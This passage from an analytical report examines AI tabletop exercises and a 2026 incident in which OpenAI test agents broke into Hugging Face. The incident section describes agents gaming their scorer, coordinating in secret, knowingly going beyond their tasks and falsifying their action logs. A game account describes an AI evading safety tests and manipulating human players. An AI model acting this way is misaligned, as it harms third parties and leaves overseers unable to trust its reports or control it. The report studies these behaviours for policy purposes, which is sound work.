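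The RAND players had wanted the government to be able to do this kind of work. Here, two companies did it within four days of the public announcement, although Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Their success depended on OpenAI noticing its agents' behaviour and being willing to come forward. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. A company that kept poorer records, or feared prosecution more, might have left the victim guessing for much longer.

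OpenAI also had some of the relevant information before the intrusion, and its report acknowledges that some of the earlier signs could have led to a faster response. Requiring developers to report such signs might therefore help a government more than a better team of investigators would, because it could allow someone to intervene before an attack.

### Establishing why the agents did it

Identifying the agents' owner took days, but explaining the agents' behaviour took more than a month. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described agents so intent on passing their test that they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were still pressing the company for details, including how the system had rationalised its actions.

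OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test's automated scoring worked, more than to steal the answers. Some had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway.

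The investigators also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it went beyond their assigned tasks. This complicates the distinction between accident and intention that the Robot Insurgency players wanted to draw. The attack on Hugging Face was an accident for OpenAI, because nobody at the company had planned it, but the agents had chosen their target and worked together for days to reach it.

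To find this out, Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and step-by-step reasoning. In Robot Insurgency, where the agents are silent, officials would have no such records unless the agents' developer came forward with them. The records that Wijk and colleagues read were not entirely reliable, because the agents had experimented with falsifying them. Roughly 7% contained some false entries, though all the cases the investigators found were small.

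The investigation was independent within limits that OpenAI set. The company chose the period under review and could remove non-public information from the published report. The scope excluded OpenAI's handling of its own investigation and a later intrusion by agents into its systems. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The three investigators spent six days at the company's offices. They could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

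OpenAI therefore used Hugging Face's evidence to establish whose agents were responsible, and the outside investigators did most to correct the account of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI also brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not aim to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. European officials in the FlowGPT exercises had even less evidence, with only the developer's own account of its model's risks. The Decoder reported that METR had already called, in the week after OpenAI's July announcement, for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

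### Containing the agents

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its systems before it knew who was responsible. It closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt damaged machines and replaced stolen logins. These were no-regret measures in the RAND players' sense, and much less disruptive than most of the players' options because Hugging Face owned the machines and could tell which ones the attacker had reached.

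AI helped with the defence, as some players in every run of Robot Insurgency had expected. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. In the European exercises, by contrast, an open-weight model was the threat, and it removed the government's leverage. A government that restricted such models after an attack would need to make sure that defenders still had AI they could use.

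Shutting down the source took ten days, even though OpenAI owned the models and controlled the computers they ran on. The company stopped the test soon after the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models involved. On 29 July, they shut down another version from the same family that was still in use.

OpenAI could at least stop the attack at its source, because the models running the agents were on its own computers and the agents used other people's machines mainly to store files and relay instructions. In Robot Insurgency, the agents have already spread through systems worldwide by the time anyone identifies them, so there is no single owner the committee can ask to shut them down.

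## Racing, spying and attacking the leader

In Intelligence Rising, states and companies attack each other deliberately, whereas nobody at OpenAI planned the attack on Hugging Face. The attacks in the game often come at the end of a familiar sequence. Companies race to build the most advanced AI, governments back them, and the teams form an American and a Chinese bloc. Each bloc tries to steal the other's research. When one is about to deploy radically transformative AI (RTAI), the other may attack to prevent it.

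The pattern would be worrying even if only a few games included every step. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use words more than numbers to describe how often they saw the main events.

| Event | Frequency, as the facilitators word it |
|---|---|
| Companies race each other when all research is public | "almost always" |
| States race by backing companies | "most games" |
| States race each other directly | "a large minority of games" |
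| Somebody steals a model's weights or research secrets | One of the most common things seen "in all games" |
| The side that is behind attacks the leader | "quite a few games" |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip plants | "around a third of the most recent games" |
| Somebody uses nuclear weapons | "a few games" |

The facilitators relied partly on memory. They do not say which games they count as recent, so readers cannot convert even the figure of a third into a number of games.

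### From a company race to two blocs

Companies race partly because a lead in research tends to grow. In 2019 the game's designers noticed that talented researchers wanted to work with each other, so a laboratory that made a breakthrough could recruit the people most likely to make the next one. Players therefore prioritise recruitment. Alphabet might open research centres in Europe and Africa, and Tencent might run recruitment drives through its popular video games.

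In the illustrative turn described earlier, four units of talent gave the American company a 52% chance of a breakthrough, and three units gave the Chinese company a 42% chance. If the American company lured away one of its rival's units, its own chance would rise to 60% and the Chinese company's would fall to 31%. A company that ignores recruitment for a turn may therefore find it hard to catch up.

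Governments join the race because they share some of the companies' goals. US government teams tend to focus on competing with China, and American companies on building AI quickly, so both favour more computing power and fewer delays. The government provides money, contracts or a partnership. Direct races between governments are less common because companies are better at research, and a government usually has to take over a company before it can compete.

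When neither government does much, American companies are more likely to reach RTAI first, but they often neglect safety, and China still sometimes responds with violence. Such violence is more common when the race is mainly between two American companies. The Chinese team then faces a possibly unsafe system that would give its rival enormous power, and it has no influence over either company.

Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that race conditions were very sensitive to who held power in the United States. A company that expects the next president to drop safety rules has less reason to slow down under the current one.

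Governments and companies from the same country form blocs without instruction from the organisers. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spend most of their turns planning together at the same table, even though the facilitator has introduced them as separate teams. The American government spends its early turns trying to persuade American companies to join it. Companies need protection from foreign hackers, and the government needs their researchers. But once they join forces, the rival bloc has reason to see every advance by a company as an advance by its government.

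### Stealing the lead

A bloc that has fallen behind can save several turns of research by stealing a rival's results. Early in the game, teams use cyber power mainly to copy or sabotage research. Governments do this more than companies, but the two sometimes work together. In one of the facilitators' examples, the US government and Microsoft attack a secret Tencent project to build RTAI. Teams also use older methods, such as bribing a rival company's employees.

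Repeated attempts favour the thief. If a thief tries once a turn and each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, a company has only about a 30% chance of keeping its work secret for three turns (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). These odds are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a thief can keep trying and the theft can't be undone.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often leads in AI research while the other leads in cyber power. A bloc that can't win the research race has good reason to invest in hacking instead. It can also gain cyber power by taking over a company. In one example, China gains a decisive advantage by nationalising the technology company Baidu. The leading bloc can respond by pooling its members' cyber power, but this uses up an action, and the theft may still succeed because a die roll decides the outcome.

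Players who concentrate on research are often surprised to find that a rival has stolen their AI model, sometimes on the last turn, after they have spent the whole game building a lead. The facilitators compare this to Nazi Germany capturing Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two of the main sites of the American atomic bomb programme, in 1944. Germany couldn't have moved an army there, but a thief can take an AI model just by copying its files.

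### Why a late theft can start a war

In Intelligence Rising, a theft on the final turn is often destabilising, even though it makes the two sides more equal. The bloc that was ahead can no longer use its lead to finish its safety research, because the thief might deploy first. The thief also has reason to deploy quickly, since it has to expect the victim to try to destroy the stolen copy.

The game's safety rules also encourage attacks. When several teams reach RTAI on the same turn, each rolls separately for whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. Suppose the original developer has a 70% chance of a safe system, and a thief that copied the model but not the safety research has a 40% chance. The chance of a safe outcome is 70% if only the developer deploys, but 28% if both do. The developer therefore has a reason to attack the thief even if it cares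 about safety and not about winning.

A theft in the middle of the game is less dangerous than one near the end because the victim has time to improve its security, negotiate or move ahead again. The facilitators compare the shock to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, which alarmed the United States but left it years to catch up. They doubt that a country would have that chance if the shock came near the end of an AI race. They regard theft as one of the most likely triggers of a full-scale conventional or nuclear war in the closing stages, unless there is one large international project to build safe RTAI.

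In some games, the shift in the balance of power instead leads the blocs to negotiate. In others, neither side reacts, and both roll dice to determine whether their systems are safe.

### Attacking before the leader deploys

Spying can also lead to an attack by showing a bloc how far behind it is. In the facilitators' main example, China and Tencent learn from published research or espionage that Alphabet is working on RTAI, and they launch a joint cyber operation to stop the project or to prepare to steal the system if Alphabet succeeds. The American bloc sometimes does the same when it is behind. Some attacks involve troops or autonomous weapons.

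The trailing bloc's choice depends heavily on how bad it thinks losing would be. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning if it waits, and the leader wins otherwise. An attack would raise its chance of winning to 20%, but would also bring a 30% chance of a war that ruins both sides. In the remaining 50% of cases, the attack would fail and the leader would still win.

| | Trailing bloc wins | Leader wins | War ruins both |
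|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Attack | 20% | 50% | 30% |

A bloc that considers a rival's victory as bad as ruin should attack, because only its own chance of winning matters to it. With these numbers, waiting becomes the better choice once the bloc values second place at more than a quarter of the value of winning.

The facilitators think states will often see second place as nearly worthless. RTAI may give its owner a decisive advantage over every other country, or other governments may believe that it does. Unless the leader has credibly promised to let them keep their independence, they may see the deployment of RTAI as a threat to their existence and feel justified in taking great risks to prevent it. This can happen even if the leader has done excellent safety work, since the other bloc may fear that the system will do exactly what its makers want.

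Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improves a game's outcome. It destroys data centres and existing safety research, and kills or scatters researchers. It also gives whoever still has a working system a strong reason to deploy it before the next strike.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan that draws partly on tabletop exercises, would make the threat of attack part of a stable arrangement. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately entering a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase echoes the Cold War idea that neither superpower would strike first if both were sure to be destroyed. The plan would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up, leaving less to steal and no clear leader to attack. Intelligence Rising suggests that a threat to destroy computing capacity would keep the peace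 only while both sides believed they could carry it out in time, and that a secret breakthrough or a successful hack could suddenly end that belief.

### Taiwan and its chips

Before the last turns, military force usually plays a small part in Intelligence Rising. The main exception is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips used to train AI. In around a third of the most recent games, chips were the main reason for China's actions towards the island, and the Chinese military invaded and seized TSMC's plants. In others, a blockade interrupted exports.

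China has two reasons to invade Taiwan. American and other Western companies would lose much of their supply of new chips, and China may gain a supply of its own if it can get the plants working again. Even if it can't, China still benefits relative to its rivals. But an invasion is also an obvious act of aggression that can bring the United States into a war well before anybody has RTAI.

Losing the plants sets Western companies back significantly but does not stop them. They still have the chips already in their data centres, and factories outside Taiwan continue to make some more. Under the rules, a team's research capacity represents its researchers, data and computing power together, so a chip shortage removes only some of the dice it rolls. If a company with four dice lost two, its chance of a breakthrough each turn would fall from 52% to 31%, and its average wait for one would rise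 from about two turns to a little over three.

The real setback might be worse than the one in the games, because the facilitators assumed that TSMC's new plants in Arizona would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027. By the time they published their study in 2024, TSMC had delayed some of that work, and they noted that the American plants would have far less capacity than those in Taiwan. Chips became so contentious that the designers added a separate system for modelling computing power after a player asked for one.

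A blockade of Taiwan's chip exports slows AI research, but it can also lower global stability, even when the two sides contain the fighting, because it provokes an American response and leaves both governments less willing to trust each other. They then spend the time gained preparing for conflict rather than improving safety. For this reason, the facilitators describe Taiwan as important but not usually a "game changer".

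The reported frequency is better evidence of how players expect China to behave than of what China would do. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in mainland China, and eight were entirely online. Most players were from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. An invasion of Taiwan is probably the Chinese military action that players have heard most about.

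### Armies in the open and hackers in secret

A large gap in either military or cyber power makes the end of a game less stable, but the facilitators found that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest tentatively that this is because states inevitably build armies in public but can often build cyber power in secret, so a rival may not know how far behind it is until an attack succeeds. Their players also seemed to think that using cyber power broke fewer norms than using force, which makes it easier to start using.

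When build-ups can be hidden, even a state that has not built much can come under suspicion. If the American team can't see how much cyber power China has, it may assume the worst and act accordingly. China, seeing only the American reaction, may conclude that the United States is about to attack. Ships are easier to count, so two governments watching each other's navies could more easily see that neither was preparing for war.

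*Red Kraken*, the July 2026 exercise for members of Congress, shows how hard it can be to interpret hacking even after it is detected. The exercise did not involve a jump in AI capability, but Beijing was played by an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. The scenario began in summer 2027, with China quarantining Taiwan and apparently preparing to attack the ports and railways that American forces would need. According to Defense One (2026), some intrusions caused immediate disruption, while others seemed designed to keep access for later. The lawmakers had to decide whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis.

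The rules rewarded concentrating on a few targets. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. A defender with 20 tokens might put two on each target, but an attacker with the same number could put five on each of four targets and win all four. According to CSIS, the American team spread its defences widely. The AI agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It then also attacked the software and services that connect shipping companies with their customers, and finally the data used to schedule cargo.

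In this game, China aimed to delay the United States. American leaders had to get the ports working again while they tried to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already fighting one. A few days' delay could decide whether American ships reached Taiwan in time, though it would hardly matter in Intelligence Rising, where a turn lasts two years. A short delay could also matter in an AI race if a system were days from deployment. The trailing side's hackers might try to delay the leader, who would be unable to tell whether a larger attack would follow.

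### When China suddenly has the better cyber AI

In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario (2026), China suddenly acquires an AI for cyber operations that is superior to America's. Girven had listed it in 2025 among the scenarios on which RAND planned to publish after-action reports. A committee advising the President has to start with the country's existing defences, whereas players in Intelligence Rising can spend several turns building up cyber power.

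The committee must also decide whether to disclose what the Chinese system can do. A public warning would help hospitals, banks and power companies prepare, and might persuade allies to act together. It could also show Beijing what American intelligence had discovered and how, and teach criminals which kinds of attack to try. Silence would protect the intelligence source but leave the most exposed organisations without a reason to spend money on an emergency. Shamir and colleagues found that officials in the European exercises faced a similar choice over how widely to share information about the criminals using FlowGPT.

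Disclosing American cyber capabilities could also make them useless. A government can still use its missiles after showing them to a rival, but if it demonstrates that it can break into a power grid, the owner may find the flaw and fix it. The United States might therefore have to choose between using a capability to deter China and saving it for a war. A vague threat avoids the problem, but Beijing might not believe it, particularly if its own AI has just searched Chinese networks for weaknesses.

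The committee's level of alarm should depend on whether a better hacking system could change the balance of power or would mainly cause expensive disruption. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, points out that publicly known cyber operations have largely failed to achieve the expected strategic effects. One obstacle is a shortage of experts, which AI could ease. Sulmeyer identifies three characteristics that have confined most operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change them to different degrees. This history is therefore a reason to doubt the most extreme predictions, but a poor guide to what an attacker with thousands of capable AI agents could do.

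Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* (2026) that the United States already lacks both the defences and the credible deterrent it needs against Chinese hacking. They recommend developing a shared picture of Chinese campaigns, finding ways to penalise China for its operations, making networks more resilient and rebuilding the federal government's capacity. All four would still be useful if China gained a much better AI system, but the committee in Cyber Surprise would not have time to carry them out.

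The US Army rehearsed a narrower version of the problem in a half-day exercise with technology companies in April 2026. In the scenario, a future Indo-Pacific crisis, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* reports that participants had to identify existing AI tools that could help on a large scale. Afterwards, the Army planned to start fielding and testing two potential units of AI agents, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The exercise could lead to such practical plans because it was about defending a network. Better tools would not settle whether a President should reveal what they can do, or strike before the other side uses its own.

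### Do the victory conditions cause the wars?

After years of running Intelligence Rising, its three lead facilitators became much more worried about the consequences of an AI race, above all a direct military conflict set off by fears over AI. They now regard an attack by the losing side as a possible catastrophe, in addition to the danger of an AI system that its makers can't control. They have also become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protects Western states' autonomy, because they think that would be far better than a global disaster.

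The rules may have contributed to the wars that changed their minds. The game offers no shared victory, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is implicitly zero-sum.

Under such rules, second place is worth nothing. This is the case in the calculation above where the trailing bloc should attack even though a war is more likely than a victory. A player who attacks may be making a sensible move in the game rather than predicting what a real president would do, since a president would also have to consider the people a war would kill. Attacking is more tempting on the final turn because there is no later turn in which to use unspent cyber power, repair a damaged alliance or suffer the consequences.

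All 43 games used formal victory conditions, so they can't show how players would behave without them. Other exercises suggest that these conditions don't fully explain players' aggression. Nobody can win RAND's Two Moonshots, yet Predd and colleagues found that belief in a first-mover advantage still made its players more aggressive, although the players never had to decide whether to start a war. The world wars in a few of the AI Futures Project's games are harder to interpret, because the project's public description doesn't explain how players win.

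Repeated play can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises a habit in cybersecurity debates of treating a frightening scenario as evidence of the threat it describes. The paper is about AI companies' plans for a catastrophic cyberattack, but its warning also applies to facilitators who have watched players go to war under rules the facilitators wrote. Their experience is good evidence that an attack can look reasonable to a team that expects to lose everything. To judge how likely a real attack is, one would also need to know whether leaders in Washington and Beijing, who were not among the players, would see second place as losing everything.

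## Trying to agree with a rival

A bloc that is losing the race in Intelligence Rising can negotiate instead of attacking. It may ask the leader to slow down, or propose that everyone build radically transformative AI (RTAI) in one international project. The facilitators found that such talks usually begin late and under time pressure. Few games reach a deal to slow or share development, and in those that do, teams often defect by continuing in secret while appearing to comply.

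### Why talks begin late

Early in a game, nobody knows who will win, so both blocs could gain from limits that apply equally to them. But the danger still looks distant, and each government has only two policy actions a turn. By the time the danger is obvious, one bloc is usually ahead and would give up much more than its rival by stopping.

A late start also leaves little time to work out the details. If a government proposes a pause in turn five of a six-turn game, the proposal takes one of its two actions, and setting up inspections may take the other. Meanwhile, a company on either side could finish RTAI.

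Governments negotiate these agreements, but companies do most of the research. A Chinese team that has merged its government and company can order the work to stop. An American government that has left its companies in charge has to persuade them first, so Beijing has less reason to trust the American commitment.

American elections can also make a long agreement look risky to China. The facilitators found China generally more consistent and rational than the United States in its efforts to reduce risk, and thought that a transfer of power to the American right could set back AI policy. Some of China's consistency comes from the game itself, since the Chinese team never faces an election.

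### Checking for secret defection

Teams can still act in secret after signing an agreement, so the game includes a check for secret defection. The result depends on verification, the arrangements for confirming that each side is doing what it promised. Stronger verification makes it harder for a team to cheat without its rival finding out.

The following example uses invented odds. Two blocs agree to stop work on RTAI for three turns, or six years. One cheats by assigning three units of talent to the work, which gives it a 42% chance of a breakthrough each turn. After the research roll, the facilitator rolls another die to see whether the other bloc discovers the project and forces it to stop. Discovery requires a six if the blocs only report on themselves, a four or higher if inspectors can visit known data centres, and a two or higher if inspectors can also track chips and electricity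 use.

| Verification (illustrative) | Chance of discovery each turn | Cheat succeeds if RTAI is one breakthrough away | Cheat succeeds if RTAI is two breakthroughs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | 17% | 72% | 29% |
| Inspections of known sites | 50% | 58% | 14% |
| Inspections and tracking of chips and power | 83% | 47% | 4% |

When RTAI is one breakthrough away, a bloc that cheats has nearly an even chance of success even under the strictest verification, because it may succeed in the first turn, before any inspection. If two breakthroughs remain, inspectors get at least one chance to catch the project in time, and strict verification leaves the cheating bloc almost no chance. Strict verification therefore helps much more when the blocs reach an agreement early.

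Verification also affects teams that would prefer to keep their word, because a team that expects its rival to cheat undetected has a reason to start its own secret project as insurance. In the illustrative turn described earlier, the US government couldn't raise China's violation without exposing its spies. An official inspection would have produced evidence it could use openly.

Real governments would find strict verification hard to arrange. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held on reducing the risk of conflict over AI. It notes that states are reluctant to reveal their capabilities, and even more reluctant to limit themselves without a guarantee that their rivals will do the same. Efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads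 easily and is hard to monitor. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a limit on hardware gradually allows more capable systems.

Shoker and colleagues also suggest that rival countries could exchange tests and safety methods without helping each other build more capable models, because safety research is largely separate from research into capabilities. These exchanges would not prove that either side had stopped work on a more powerful system, but they could give specialists from both countries some experience of working together before their governments attempted a stricter agreement.

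### Promising the loser a future

The facilitators came to think that a good outcome needs early recognition, years of trust-building and rigorous verification, as well as an assurance that each state will keep its autonomy whoever builds RTAI first. Each turn covers two years, so trust-building has to start in the first or second turn, when most players are still busy with recruitment and research.

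The assurance matters because it changes what second place is worth. In the earlier calculation about whether to attack, the trailing bloc did better to wait once it valued second place at more than a quarter of a victory. If keeping its independence under a rival's RTAI were worth 60% of a victory to that bloc, and losing it were worth nothing, the bloc should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that the winner will keep its promise (0.25 ÷ 0.6). With these values, a promise can prevent a war even if the trailing bloc sees only a 50% chance that it will be kept.

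If RTAI gives its owner a decisive advantage, others may be unable to force the owner to keep an agreement it signed while it was weaker. Inspectors who confirm that a data centre is idle today still can't confirm how a government will behave once it has that advantage. A joint project partly solves this problem by giving each side some control over the system before either has to trust the other with it, but it requires the leader to give up its lead.

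The facilitators' conditions make sense, but few games met them. The facilitators also ruled on whether treaties passed and whether players got away with cheating, so the conditions reflect their understanding of international politics as well as what players did.

### Two games with opposite endings

One person who played two versions of the AI Futures Project's game later described an American-led pause in the first and a Chinese attempt to bring one about in the second. In the first, the US executive was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player would expect of a real administration. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

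In the second game, China was the worried and competent government. It considered both an AI-caused catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The leading companies, the AI safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and this time the AIs won easily.

The player's explanation is that China had much less leverage. The United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries. If talks failed, it could still expect to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China's prospects without a deal were so poor that it would accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. When China made the proposal, it had nothing comparable to offer. Even if it led in safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it could not persuade an American government and a leading company that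 did not care about the risk. It couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington.

For example, a government that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning everything by racing has little reason to accept half in a deal. If it thought the risk of a takeover cut that chance to 40%, half would be an improvement. China's best hope may therefore have been to raise Washington's estimate of the danger with evidence that American officials would trust.

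That evidence was hard to find. The AI in the second game sought power but observed some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they looked mainly for flagrant misconduct. The AI was also highly persuasive and used conflicts between the human players to advance its own goals. Once every important player relied on AI advisers, a disagreement between Washington and Beijing gave it a chance to do so. The player doubted that real systems would be as persuasive.

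Non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres also removed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip plants even more important, because a month of their production now equalled a larger share of the computing power that remained. The player pointed out that a much more efficient AI design requiring a new kind of chip could have a similar effect without any attack. Either event could upset an agreement that limits each side to a share of the world's chips, since whoever controlled new production could soon overtake everyone else.

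Each result comes from a single run, so the contrast makes the explanation worth testing but doesn't prove it. The person playing the AI draws its goals from a range of possibilities, so the second AI may simply have been more dangerous. One organiser thought China could have bargained more boldly, and wanted to rerun the scenario with China pushing for a deal from the start. China would have to move quickly, because play begins only about nine months before superintelligence.

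### A back channel to Beijing

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted China's help against rogue agents and had a week at most to arrange it. They wanted both governments to set up a back channel, a discreet line between officials outside ordinary diplomacy, before any crisis. Officials on each side could then get to know the threat and each other, and use the channel to coordinate a response. Smith and colleagues report that players also wanted written plans for rapid international cooperation, because they expected diplomatic channels to be hard to build in time.

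The first official US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, suggests why early practice matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, attributes the dialogue's lack of progress to mismatched delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. In an emergency like Robot Insurgency, a committee could lose days finding out that it had the wrong people on the call.

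Carnegie also argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades looser chip controls for Chinese safety commitments. Chips are one of the few things Washington could offer that Beijing badly wants, so ruling them out makes a broad agreement less likely. But chip deliveries are easier to verify than safety commitments, and China could keep the chips if it later broke the deal.

In September 2026, the two governments agreed to something closer to what the RAND players had wanted. After a summit in Washington, they said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of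 talking*, 2026). President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

A channel of this kind could help with an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion if the agents and their victim were in different countries. The two companies found the source by comparing evidence that neither could fully interpret alone, and governments could share the same kind of evidence. Deciding whether to believe the other side would be harder. A government would call the attack an accident whether it had lost control of its agents or ordered the attack. Previous exchanges about smaller incidents would give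 officials some basis for judging which explanation was more likely.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose building that experience through regular meetings. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both governments see some value in attending.

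The two countries have also made statements about restraint that need much less verification than a pause would. In 2024 both said humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that neither side made its policy depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

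A government that would keep humans in charge anyway gains little by secretly breaking a commitment to do so. The agreements that fail in Intelligence Rising require a team to give up something it still wants, so the team remains tempted to cheat after signing. Success with the easier kind of commitment is therefore weak evidence that the same governments could keep to a pause.

### Practising with the other side

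Rivals could also play these games together. Shoker and colleagues list the tabletop exercise as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces hostility and the risk that one state misreads another. They suggest that competitors could hold them in "Track II" settings, where experts meet without formally representing their governments. Each side might learn how the other handles an emergency, what it would find threatening and which scenarios it has overlooked.

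Locked Shields, a cyber exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre, attracted more than 2,000 specialists from 32 countries in 2022, but Shoker and colleagues warn that even a simulation can be hard to organise between states that distrust each other. Players who reveal how their government would respond to an attack may help a future attacker, but if they hide it, the other side learns little.

Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts are the closest well-documented activity. One series met in Thailand in May 2024, at the same time as the official dialogue in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Another, between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, has continued even when tensions were high. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this more to shared interest than to trust, since both governments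 recognise that AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. Participants can also explore a subject before their governments settle on a position.

In an exercise, the same people would also have to decide what to do as the situation changed and respond to each other's decisions. The second turn of Robot Insurgency might be a practical place to start, because both governments would want to stop the agents and neither would need to discuss how it might attack the other. Chinese players could also show whether Beijing would welcome the cooperation that all four American groups were counting on.

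## Deploying the system despite safety doubts

Agreements to slow down are rare in Intelligence Rising and often break, so a game usually reaches a point where a team has finished radically transformative AI (RTAI) and must decide whether to deploy it. In the 43 games they studied, Gruetzemacher and colleagues never saw a team delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many players came from backgrounds where people know about AI risk, and players representing companies had often told the other teams how much safety mattered.

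The facilitators kept written records of only 17 games, but a team that stopped at the last moment would have been memorable. Exact recall therefore matters less for this finding than for their estimates of how often thefts or invasions occurred. Suppose "almost all" means 40 games, with one deploying team in each. If such teams waited 7% of the time, the chance of seeing no delays in 40 games would be only about 5% (0.93⁴⁰). Similar players under the same rules would therefore probably wait less than 7% of the time, though the rules themselves may discourage waiting.

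Some teams took safety seriously before they reached this decision. Chinese government teams tended to prioritize it, and the games China won were often those in which teams had reduced safety risks as far as they could. Players portrayed China as at least as diligent as the US government, and companies as less responsible than either, especially near the end. American companies usually keep control over deployment even when they partner with the government, so the final decision often falls to the kind of team that neglects safety most.

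### Urging safety on others

Companies spend a lot of time persuading governments, including their rival's, that AI safety is important. Most of this happens in the negotiations at the start of a turn, when talking doesn't use up talent or policy actions. Some companies also put researchers on safety projects, occasionally coordinating with each other, or set up a joint safety organisation with a government.

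Companies trying to reach RTAI nevertheless assign most of their talent to basic research that makes AI more capable. They either ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to share the cost. In one of the facilitators' examples, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, but secretly continues to advance it.

The facilitators call this behaviour hypocritical and attribute the cut corners to the race. But a company can sincerely want safer AI and still prefer that someone else do the work. If a government completes a safety technology and shares it, the company benefits without diverting any of its own researchers. A company that does the work itself may fall behind.

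Government players often fail to take up safety work. Some are still busy with misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons when companies are pursuing radically transformative AI (RTAI). Teams also rarely prioritize audits, which could reveal how little safety research the companies have done.

As RTAI approaches, companies rush to assign talent to the missing safety technologies, and urge other teams to do the same, while preparing to deploy. This often comes too late, and the odds from the illustrative turn described earlier suggest why. In that turn, a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. If a company with five units of talent needs two more safety technologies, and puts two units on one and three on the other in the final turn, it has about a 13% chance of completing both and a 40% chance of completing neither.

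If the company had instead put two units on safety in each of five turns, working on one technology at a time, its chance of completing both would have been about 48%. But that would have left only three units for capability research and cut its chance of a breakthrough each turn from 60% to 42%. A company that expects its rivals to put nothing into safety may be unwilling to accept that reduction.

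### When several teams deploy at once

More than one team often reaches RTAI on the final turn. A breakthrough in basic research may become public because the team that made it publishes it or the facilitator announces that someone else has independently discovered it. Several companies can then train and deploy RTAI in the same turn. Each team rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe.

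If each of *n* systems independently has the same chance *p* of being safe, the chance that all are safe is *pⁿ*. For three systems that are each 80% likely to be safe, the chance that all three are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The values below are illustrative.

| Chance that each system is safe | One system | Two systems | Three systems | Five systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
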